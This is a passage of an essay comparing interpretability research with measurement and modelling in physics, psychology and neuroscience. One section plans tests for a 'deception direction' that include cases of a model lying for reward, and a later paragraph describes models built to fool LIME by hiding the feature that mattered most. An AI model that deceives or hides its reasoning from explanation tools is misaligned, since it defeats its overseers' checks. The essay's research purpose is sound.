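However, comparability can't show that air expands evenly. Suppose someone relabels every air thermometer so that a reading of $t$ becomes $t^2/100$. The marks at 0 and 100 don't move, and two thermometers that both read 50 now both read 25. They agree as perfectly as before, but the old and new scales can't both be even. As the NYU notes point out, Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature. The test could also have failed to select a single type of thermometer, if two types had passed and contradicted each other, or if none had passed.

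The physicist Ernst Mach later concluded from the circle that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid by convention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that this neglects how much the evidence limited the choice. Regnault's experiments didn't prove that air was the right fluid, but they gave physicists a good reason to stop using mercury at high temperatures.

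### Correcting an instrument with its own readings

Physicists made further progress by using imperfect instruments to improve those same instruments, a process that Chang calls epistemic iteration. The NYU notes illustrate it with a problem that Fahrenheit faced when measuring the temperature of mixed fluids. The mixing vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which the experiment is meant to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and then repeating the experiment with the vessel starting at the measured temperature.

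Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60°C, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the first reading is

$$0.9\times 60+0.1\times 50=59 .$$

Starting the vessel at 59°C gives a reading of 59.9°C, and the next round gives 59.99°C. Every reading is wrong, but the error shrinks by a factor of ten each round.

Physicists later used a similar method to correct gas thermometers towards William Thomson's absolute scale, which he had defined from the theory of heat engines. They also checked different instruments against each other. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None of these was beyond doubt at such low temperatures, but all gave about −40°C.

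Successive correction doesn't always work. Newton's method for solving equations also revises a guess step by step, but it may never converge if the first guess is bad. Fortunately for thermometry, its corrections converged, and a successful theory of heat eventually explained why gases make good thermometers.

### What plays these parts for a feature

The same circularity affects a claimed sentiment direction. Let $X$ be how positive a text is in the network's representation, and let $Y$ be the dot product of the activation with the direction. To check that $Y$ rises linearly with $X$, a researcher would need another way to measure $X$. Researchers usually substitute human ratings, which measure the text rather than the network's state. When Lyngbaek and colleagues found that neutral texts lay off the line between positive and negative ones, the ratings weren't enough to determine whether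 the network represented sentiment along a curve or just had a different concept of sentiment from the raters.

We can test an SAE's comparability by retraining it with another random seed. The seed shouldn't affect which features the SAE finds, just as the type of glass shouldn't affect a thermometer's reading. By this test, SAEs look more like mercury thermometers than air thermometers, since most of the features that Paulo and Belrose examined did not recur in a second run.

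It isn't always clear whether two SAEs should find the same features. If two thermometers give different readings for the same bath of water, at least one is wrong. But if a small dictionary has one feature for base64 and a larger one has three, both may be acceptable descriptions. The principle of single value is plausible for temperature but doubtful for features, because nobody has established that a network has only one correct list of them. A comparability test for SAEs therefore has to state in advance what should stay the same, whether single directions, the subspaces they span or the predictions someone makes from them.

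Instruments can also agree without measuring anything. Thermometers with "20" painted on them would agree perfectly at any temperature. Probes trained on networks with random weights can be just as consistent, so tests of agreement need a null model for comparison.

The best candidates for fixed points are features that a researcher has planted, or facts that the rules of a task determine, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. Research on Othello also shows successive correction. Researchers first probed the network for the colour of each piece, an ordinary human category. They got much better results when they revised the category to suit the network and probed for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move.

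Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch, and a theory explained the match, so people now believe the thermometer when the two disagree. Sentiment directions are still at the first stage, because researchers have no theory that would justify believing a direction over human raters when the two disagree.

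### Construct validity in psychology

Cronbach and Meehl were interested in thermometers because psychologists have a harder version of the problem. An employer can check an aptitude test against later job performance, but no single outcome counts as anxiety itself, so a psychologist can't check an anxiety test the same way. Cronbach and Meehl called a postulated attribute like anxiety a construct. They proposed judging the test by whether its scores fit a nomological network, a set of lawful relations that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

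"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives a hypothetical example in which scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweaty palms, but it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead.

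Further results make it more likely that the test measures anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. The correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, although a test of ambition should show some. These negligible correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the positive ones do, because they rule out ambition as an alternative.

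Cronbach and Meehl also warn against agreement that is too good. Churchgoers should usually score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes towards the church. But a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance instead, since some people attend without enthusiasm and others approve of the church but stay at home.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it, so they proposed that psychologists measure several traits by several methods. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement between measures of traits that are supposed to differ is discriminant evidence.

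Many published tests did badly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test for both traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with word-association scores for courtesy. The scores therefore depended more on the method used than on the trait being measured.

### Validating a "deception" direction

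Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer some questions honestly and others deceptively, subtracts the average activations, and calls the result a deception direction. Its accuracy at telling the two sets apart is like the correlation with sweaty palms. The larger claim needs a network of predictions, and writing one down requires a view of what deception is. On one reasonable view, a model deceives when it tries to make someone believe what its own information indicates is false. This implies predictions that rival interpretations would get wrong:

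| Case | Score if the direction measures deception | Rival interpretation that predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies for a reward without being told to | High | It measures the instruction to deceive |
| The model ignores an instruction to deceive and answers truthfully | Low | It measures the instruction to deceive |
| The model makes an honest mistake | Low | It measures false statements |
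| The model misleads someone with a true statement | High | It measures false statements |
| A character lies in a story that the user requested | Low | It measures text about lying |

In the second case, accuracy can be too high. A model told to deceive will sometimes tell the truth anyway. If the direction still sorts every answer by the preceding instruction, it is measuring the instruction, just as the perfect church scale would measure attendance.

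Campbell and Fiske's procedure also compares the deception direction with other directions, which can reveal problems that testing it alone would miss. Suppose the deception score correlates at 0.50 with a behavioural test, which checks whether the model contradicts an answer it gives when it has nothing to gain by lying. That correlation alone would look like decent convergent evidence. If the deception score also correlates at 0.70 with the score from a fiction direction, built from the same layer by the same subtraction, the two directions may both be responding to something that has little to do with lying, such as how unusual a prompt is.

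Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language models. The paper is about benchmarks, which score a model's answers, rather than directions inside a model. To measure reasoning, for example, Freiesleben recommends that researchers first write down how it relates to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and to other capabilities, such as working memory. They should then design benchmarks and check whether the scores are related in the same way.

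Most of this advice also applies to directions, but correlations between benchmark scores are computed across many models, while correlations between scores along directions are computed across texts within a single model. Another model has a different activation space. So if a deception direction passes every test in one model, that is only indirect evidence that a direction found by the same method in another model is valid.

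A failed prediction doesn't show whether the measure or the prediction was wrong. If the score is high for lying characters in stories, the direction may be a poor measure of deception, or the researcher may have been wrong to exclude fictional lies from the definition. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature, and it seems wise to doubt directions first too. A researcher who instead drops the prediction about stories keeps the direction by changing what "deception" means, and a reader of the final report may still take the word in its ordinary sense.

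The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks no such pattern of correlations is enough. He says a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because the internal mechanisms found so far are mostly for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

Part of Borsboom's condition can be tested for a direction. A researcher can change the model's reason to deceive, for example by offering or removing a reward, while keeping the topic and wording as similar as possible, and check whether the score changes too. Adding the direction to an activation doesn't test this, because it raises the score by definition. Whether the state affects the model's answers needs a separate test. The truthfulness probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied would have done poorly on that test, since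 they could change its reading a lot while changing few answers.

Tal questions whether the example of temperature applies to people. What counts as well-being depends partly on ethical judgements that vary with context, so repeated correction may never converge on one questionnaire. Deception is probably similar, since we can't tell from activations whether a tactful omission should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to use several measures for fuzzy concepts such as poverty instead of a single scale. Separate measures for stating falsehoods, concealing information and pursuing a hidden aim might likewise be more useful than a single deception score.

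### What brain scans taught neuroscientists

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, can measure inside the systems they study, and their experience shows how much can still go wrong. In the best-known example, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon in 2009 while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested each of 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, for activity related to the photographs, and 16 passed a threshold of $p<0.001$. Noise alone would put about eight voxels over that threshold on average, and sometimes more. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

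*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake in a BERT with random weights. It correlates the main axes of variation in each layer with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and without a correction, some of the correlations appear significant. The paper calls this the easy case because a standard correction removes the apparent significance.

A correction doesn't help when analysts make different but defensible choices. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and on several hypotheses a sizeable minority reached the opposite conclusion from the majority. Someone who read only one team's paper would not have known about this disagreement. In interpretability, a single group can run many of the alternative analyses itself, as *Explanation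 Multiplicity* did for circuits, so there is less excuse for reporting only one.

A third problem lies in the interpretation of activity that is real. If a brain region is often active when people are afraid, it's tempting to conclude from activity in that region that someone is afraid. Poldrack (2006) called this reverse inference. Its strength depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. With $M$ for the mental process and $A$ for the activity, Bayes' rule gives

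$$P(M\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A\mid M)\,P(M)+P(A\mid \text{not }M)\,P(\text{not }M)} .$$

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. In a database of brain-imaging results, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 0.5, activity in the area raises it only to 0.69.

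Labels on features invite the same inference. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive answers and 2% of honest ones, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive. When the feature fires, the probability of deception is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.02\times 0.999}\approx 0.043 ,$$

so about 96% of its alarms are false. A description based on the feature's strongest examples would not reveal this. Researchers are better placed than Poldrack was to measure the rate of false alarms, because they can run the model on millions of ordinary texts. They still need some way of telling which of those texts are deceptive.

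### A microprocessor as a patient

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether better recordings would solve most of neuroscientists' problems, using a system that could be recorded perfectly and whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience, as if it were a brain.

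One method was to remove each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to call any of these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because they do simple jobs, such as contributing to the addition of two numbers, and one game happened to depend on them in a way that the others didn't.

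Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They found several, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. The methods detected some real structure, including the chip's clock signal, but fell far short of the explanation an engineer would give in terms of registers, adders and instructions.

This is the neuroscience case most similar to interpretability, because Jonas and Kording could observe everything, repeat any run and alter any part. Noise and limited access can't explain the failure. Removing transistors is a form of ablation, and looking for transistors whose activity tracks brightness resembles labelling neurons by the inputs that activate them. The transistor was the wrong unit for explaining a game, and three games were too few to reveal what a transistor does in general.

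The comparison has limits. Engineers designed the chip with few spare parts, so removing a single transistor often stops it, whereas trained networks tend to tolerate small damage. Interpretability researchers also have more precise tools than removal. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors added numbers could have swapped in values from another run and checked whether the sum changed accordingly, as in an interchange intervention. But they would already have needed the idea of an adder, which the methods that Jonas and Kording tested didn't provide.

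### Exact access without an agreed unit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". They count it as a natural science because its researchers form hypotheses and test them by experiment. But the networks it studies are artificial, and they are also formal objects, since each is a mathematical function. Physicists usually start from observations and look for the mathematics behind them, whereas interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and run experiments to understand it.

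Full access to the network gives interpretability researchers advantages that no physicist, psychologist or neuroscientist has. They can observe, repeat and alter any computation exactly. They can also test a model on the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which makes a full set of convergent and discriminant tests easy to run. Null models also take little computation, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several kinds need only one run of the network. Interpretability should therefore be able to avoid false positives like those in the dead salmon study almost entirely. Sampling error remains, because any set of texts is only a sample, but researchers can usually collect more texts.

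Researchers with exact access to a model still have to work out what to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. The methods are similar, but the results in physics are more consistent. Different experiments give nearly the same value for the charge of an electron, while two SAEs trained on the same data learn mostly different features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that features are generally not neurons, but work on neurons in 2026 has put that in question. Physicists who disagree about a particle's mass still agree on what counts as measuring it, and interpretability researchers have no such agreement about features.

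Interpretability has no agreed unit either. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, so laboratories anywhere can check their instruments against the same definition. A score of 4 along a sentiment direction has no shared definition. Its zero depends on which texts the researcher used, and its size depends on the length they chose for the vector. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 60°C isn't twice as hot as 30°C, but a step from 30 to 40 is the same size as a step from 50 to 60. A researcher who claimed that steps in a sentiment score were equal would have to show that the score rises evenly with what the network represents. Physicists had the same question about whether mercury expands evenly with temperature.

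Physicists also had the advantage that water behaves the same way everywhere, so a fixed point established in Geneva worked equally well in Paris, and still does. Each new language model has its own activation space, and developers replace their models every few months. A direction calibrated on one model must be recalibrated for the next, so researchers could standardise the calibration procedure rather than the direction itself.

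*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmarks need a discipline of "model metrology", with people whose main job is to build and criticise tests. Microscopy went through a similar change. Early microscopists built the instruments they used, and specialists took over only when the instruments became too complex. The argument applies at least as well to interpretability, where the inventors of a method often choose the tests it has to pass.

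Interpretability researchers could check their measurements for consistency before they agree on what a feature is. Regnault compared thermometers decades before physicists had the modern theory of temperature, and he needed only a list of changes that shouldn't affect the reading. For a deception direction, that list could include changes to the random seed, the sample of training texts, the wording of the instruction to deceive and the topic of the questions. Two research groups that disagree about whether a model can really deceive could still agree that a direction is not useful if changing the topic reverses the result.

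## Idealisation: when a false assumption still helps

Physicists use the ideal gas law, which treats gases as expanding exactly in proportion to their temperature, even though they know that no real gas does. The law is an idealisation, which *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) defines as an intentional distortion in a theory or model. Sullivan's example is the London Underground map, which shows winding tunnels as straight lines. The distortion helps passengers plan a journey, but it would be dangerous for anyone who relied on the map when drilling foundations nearby.

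### Idealisation, approximation, abstraction and error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses a pendulum to explain the philosopher John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation. "This pendulum takes roughly two seconds to swing" is an approximation, an inexact statement about a real pendulum. If we instead calculate the period for a weight of no size on a string of no mass, we are using an idealisation, an imaginary pendulum that stands in for the real one.

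An abstraction leaves things out without misrepresenting them. For example, a model that tracks only the positions of the planets omits their colour. An error is unintended, unlike an idealisation, but may distort a model just as badly. One example is the omission of the rescaling step from Reblitz-Richardson's attribution for OLMo-3.

The statement that an activation $x$ is close to an SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ is an approximation. A researcher who knows that the two differ but explains the network's behaviour as if it had computed $\hat x$ is idealising. The linear representation hypothesis can be a hypothesis or an idealisation. If some features are curves, someone who believes that every feature is a direction is mistaken, but someone who knows about the curves and uses directions because they are easier to work with is idealising.

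A deliberate distortion can still do harm. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

### The ideal gas and its corrections

The ideal gas law relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas:

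$$PV=nRT,$$

where $R$ is a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. Both assumptions are false. The van der Waals equation corrects for them with two numbers that differ from gas to gas:

$$\Big(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\Big)(V-nb)=nRT .$$

The number $b$ is the volume that a mole of molecules makes unavailable to the others, and $a$ measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, which reduces their pressure on the walls. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again. When the gas is thin, the equation simplifies to

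$$\frac{PV}{nRT}\approx 1+\frac{n}{V}\Big(b-\frac{a}{RT}\Big).$$

The ideal gas law sets this ratio to exactly 1, so its error is proportional to the density $n/V$. This is why the law works at low pressure, where the molecules are far apart. For carbon dioxide, $a$ is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol² and $b$ about 0.043 L/mol. For a mole of the gas at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the corrected equation gives 0.994 bar. In a half-litre container, they give 49.9 and 40.0 bar.

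The two corrections have opposite signs, so at some temperatures they nearly cancel. A good prediction at such a temperature is no evidence that either assumption is harmless by itself.

The van der Waals equation is also an idealisation, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this doesn't matter, because physicists only need a description that is more realistic in the relevant respect to justify an idealisation. They are replying to some philosophers who think the justification would require a complete and true description of the system, which nobody ever has.

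### Showing that the false part makes no difference

You can defend a false model by showing that its result doesn't depend on the false part. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a good explanatory model distorts only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. The ideal gas law meets this standard for thin gases, because including the forces between molecules barely changes the predicted pressure. The defence fails for the gas in the half-litre container, where those forces do make a difference.

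According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela Potochnik and Collin Rice object that models can explain even when they distort things that matter. For example, biologists often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is). Drift can determine which genes survive in a small population, but a model without it may still explain how natural selection favours a trait.

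Scientists also can't always add the missing detail back gradually, as van der Waals did. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. As Luo and Chua recount, physicists long suspected that the symmetry assumption produced the singularities, but the equations were too difficult to solve without it. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking didn't solve them, but proved from much more general conditions that singularities would still occur, using a somewhat different definition of a singularity. The new models did not assume perfect symmetry, though they had other idealisations.

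### When models with different false assumptions agree

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended this kind of comparison as a general method. If several models simplify a problem in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications. William Wimsatt later extended this method, now known as robustness analysis, to other sciences. Michael Weisberg added that researchers should identify what the models have in common, since this produces the result.

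A model of pests and their predators shows both the strength of the method and its main weakness. Let $N$ be the number of pests and $Q$ the number of predators, and suppose a pesticide kills both at the same rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN-cNQ-\delta N,\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=ecNQ-mQ-\delta Q .$$

Here $r$ is the pests' growth rate, $c$ the rate at which predators catch them, $e$ the number of new predators per pest eaten, and $m$ the predators' natural death rate. The predators' numbers are steady when

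$$N=\frac{m+\delta}{ec},$$

so using more pesticide leaves more pests, because it also kills the predators that keep them down. The model unrealistically lets pests multiply without limit when there are no predators. If we add a limit, the first equation changes but the second doesn't, so the steady number of pests is the same. The surprising result seems robust.

But both versions assume that predators never get in each other's way. If they do, the second equation gains a term $-gQ^2$, and the steady number of pests (without the limit on their growth) becomes

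$$N=\frac{1}{ec}\Big[m+\frac{gr}{c}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{g}{c}\Big)\Big].$$

When $g$ is larger than $c$, more pesticide means fewer pests. The agreement between the first two models did not reveal this because both relied on the same crucial assumption.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raise this objection in general form. If every model is false, the models may agree because of something they share rather than because of how the world is. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends robustness analysis as something close to confirmation, at least in that field. As the pest example suggests, agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that vary between the models, but it is no evidence about the assumptions they share.

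### Interpretability methods that share linearity

Many interpretability methods assume linearity, so they can agree for the same bad reason. Suppose a network encodes a text's sentiment $s$, which is spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, as the point

$$(s,\;1-s^2).$$

Negative texts lie at one end of a curve, positive texts at the other and neutral texts in the middle, much like the banana-shaped curve that Lyngbaek and colleagues found. A researcher looks for a sentiment direction in three ways: by subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, by fitting a linear regression, and by finding the direction in which activations vary most. All three methods return $(1,0)$.

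Each method could only have returned a direction, so their perfect agreement is not evidence that the network represents sentiment along a straight line rather than a curve. If the researcher deletes the direction, a later layer can still use the second coordinate to distinguish neutral texts from strongly worded ones.

The same limit applies to the five methods that Tigges and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. Their similar results are evidence about where a sentiment direction lies, if there is one, but not about whether a direction is the right kind of object to look for. Likewise, the five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained all rebuild activations by adding up directions, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed any curves.

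Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA and an attribution graph both suggested that the model had relied on its own answer over the rigged tool's. An NLA can produce a plausible but false explanation, and a graph can miss a mechanism, but there is no obvious reason for both failures to produce the same account.

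### Must an explanation of a network be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, we could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust it.

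Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Courts in the United States use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin recommends using models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. One such model has three rules, about age and past crimes, and predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

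The argument about race is the stronger of the two because it holds even if the explanation matches every output. The 90% argument shows only that users need to know where an explanation fails. The ideal gas law is at least slightly wrong about nearly every gas, but engineers can still rely on it where they know the error is small. Rudin's alternative is also hard to apply to language models. The evidence that readable models are just as accurate comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful variables, and nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a language model.

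Will Fleisher replied to this kind of criticism in 2022, in a defence that Sullivan discusses. He argues that scientists gain understanding from idealised models, so an explanation of a network can also provide understanding even if it is partly false. His main example is LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model doesn't work the way the network does, but Fleisher argues that it simplifies, shows which features make a difference, and picks out the pattern of causes that the user is interested in, as good idealisations do. In one well-known demonstration, LIME revealed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

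Zerilli offers a different defence in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. We usually judge people's decisions by their stated beliefs and aims, without knowing what happened in their brains. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. The COMPAS dispute is a difficult case for this view, because an explanation based on race might track the scores well and still wrongly imply that the program bases them on race.

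### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not an objection, but points out that Fleisher considers what methods like LIME aim to do, not whether they succeed. Sullivan proposes five checks to separate idealisation from deception. The table applies them to the ideal gas law at low pressure.

| Criterion | What to ask | Answer for the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|
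| Purpose | What is the distortion for? | Understanding how pressure, volume and temperature are related |
| Practice | How do researchers produce the distortion, and why is that legitimate? | They remove forces that barely affect the result |
| Ideals | What should this kind of idealisation achieve? | Simplicity, without losing anything that makes a difference |
| Rules | Which test shows that it succeeds? | Put the forces back and check that the prediction hardly changes |
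| User-facing explanation | Do users know what is false? | Physicists usually do |

For attribution methods, Sullivan considers several possible rules. One requires the explanation $e$ to give the same output as the black-box model $b$ on every input:

$$e(x)=b(x)\quad\text{for all }x .$$

Another concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any set $Y$ of them from the full set of features $X$ should leave the model's decision unchanged:

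$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X).$$

Either rule can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with at least a stated probability. LIME and SHAP fail the first rule in its strict form. Sullivan cites a 2019 study in which even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests the second rule.

Suppose a bank's model rejects anyone who owes more than £20,000 or earns less than £30,000, and an applicant owes £40,000 and earns £15,000. If LIME changes these figures only slightly, the bank's model rejects every altered copy of the application. LIME's linear model then predicts rejection every time and gives debt and income no weight. It matches the bank's model on every copy but fails the second rule, because replacing both figures with those of a typical successful applicant would change the decision. Replacing only one would not.

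Whether this explanation is deceptive depends on what the bank tells the applicant. It would be false to say that debt and income didn't matter, but the bank can truthfully say that small changes to them won't help, which is useful to someone deciding whether to apply again next month. Sullivan makes a similar point about advice on how to reverse a decision. Such advice may leave out a factor that the person can't change, such as gender, but the advice must not then be presented as the reason for the decision.

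Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort things that make a difference, and suggests using several methods together. Using several might also make deception harder. In one study, models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although models designed to fool SHAP also affected LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict.

### Is an SAE's reconstruction error harmless?

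The same criteria apply to an SAE, which explains $\hat x$ and leaves the error $x-\hat x$ unexplained. If the purpose is to find out why a model refused a request, the obvious test is to run the model with $\hat x$ in place of $x$ and check that it still refuses.

A good reconstruction score can't replace this test. If the SAE reconstructs the activation $x=(10,1)$ as $\hat x=(10,0)$, the squared error is only about 1% of the activation's squared length. But if the model refuses whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5, the SAE has lost the information that triggers the refusal.

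Errors in real replacement models often matter. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder, for example, changed the next token on half of their test prompts. Their graphs do well on Sullivan's last criterion because the error nodes show how little a graph explains in cases like the disguised malware request. A list of the active features alone would not have shown this.

Researchers can also look for patterns in the error. Luo and Chua describe how astronomers did this with the moon. A first calculation from Newton's law of gravitation gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns, which led some to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a step further and accounted for the rest, showing that the error came from the simplified calculation rather than the law.

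In the example of the curved sentiment representation, the best straight line explains 79% of the variance. The error that remains is

$$\tfrac13-s^2$$

in the second coordinate, which is positive for neutral texts and negative for strongly worded ones. Random noise would not depend on sentiment like this, so the pattern is a clue that the line should be a curve. For an SAE, a researcher could test whether a probe can predict a property from the error alone, and whether the error grows on particular kinds of text.

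### What the comparison with physics lacks

An engineer can use the van der Waals equation to estimate the error of the ideal gas law from density and temperature before relying on the law. Interpretability researchers rarely have anything like this. The closest equivalent for linear features is the guarantee from Garg and colleagues, which gives the number of dimensions a network needs for each feature to be readable with small error. But that number depends on how many features the network has and how many are active at once. Researchers usually estimate these with an SAE, whose own assumptions are in question.

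We should not hold interpretability to a standard that physics often fails to meet. In 1949 Freeman Dyson justified a calculation method in quantum electrodynamics by its success in applications, because nobody could prove that it was mathematically sound. Luo and Chua think this was reasonable, although a theoretical explanation came only in the 1970s. On their view, physicists can justify an idealised model by a record of predictions whose errors stay small across many settings and shrink as the model improves. A model can also lose that justification, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom did when its errors persisted despite many refinements.

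Even a good theory leaves some risk. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that nobody can test completely. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail.

Interpretability researchers could keep a similar record of how often an SAE's errors change the output for each type of text. It would be less reliable than a physicist's record, because it may not apply to the next model. Some models may also be built to defeat the method. The designers of the models that fooled LIME knew how it alters its inputs, and they used this to hide the feature that mattered most to the models' decisions. A long record of accurate explanations for ordinary models would not have predicted that failure.

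## Adequacy for a purpose: when an assumption is good enough

LIME explained one ordinary classifier well enough to reveal that the classifier relied on snow, but it gave false explanations of models built to fool it. Developers checking their own classifier can reasonably accept that weakness, but a regulator examining a model from a company with something to hide can't. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives a general account of such judgements, in which a scientific model is good or bad only relative to a particular purpose, set of users and set of conditions.

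A test can support the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, even when the model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false. Most models do, so no observation could confirm the whole model. Scientists often say that agreement with observations confirms a model, but Parker, a philosopher of science, thinks this invites overconfidence. Someone who believes the whole model is confirmed may go on to trust its other results, including those that the false assumptions spoil.

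### Working once and working reliably

Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context of use if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. For a model $M$, a user $U$, a method of use $W$, circumstances $B$ and a purpose $P$, the second condition is

$$\Pr\big(U\text{ achieves }P \;\big|\; U\text{ uses }M\text{ by method }W\text{ in circumstances }B\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

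Parker gives no fixed value for $\varepsilon$, because the reliability needed depends partly on what is at stake. For example, a model of storm surges (local rises in sea level near a hurricane) is adequate in its context if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure in a climate like today's, nearly always predict correctly whether the water will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours.

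A model can be adequate in one instance by luck. A climate scientist may correctly conclude from a model that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even if the same procedure often gives wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Parker doubts that luck could produce success throughout a context, unless the context is so narrow that it covers only a few occasions.

Most case studies in interpretability are evidence about single instances. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an NLA helped researchers find faulty training data. The NLA was adequate on that occasion, but this doesn't tell us how often its descriptions would lead someone to the cause of a fault. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ independent attempts, the lowest success rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is

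$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every attempt has succeeded, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 5% after one attempt and 74% after ten. The bound reaches 95% after 59 attempts. This calculation assumes that the count includes every attempt, but researchers tend to publish the ones that worked.

A purpose can include conditions on how the user achieves it. In Parker's example, a forecaster may want to be right for roughly the right reasons. An engineer who needs warnings of bad behaviour may not care why a probe gives them. But an auditor who reports that a model recognised a test needs the probe to respond to that recognition and not to the format of the questions.

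### The same method in different hands
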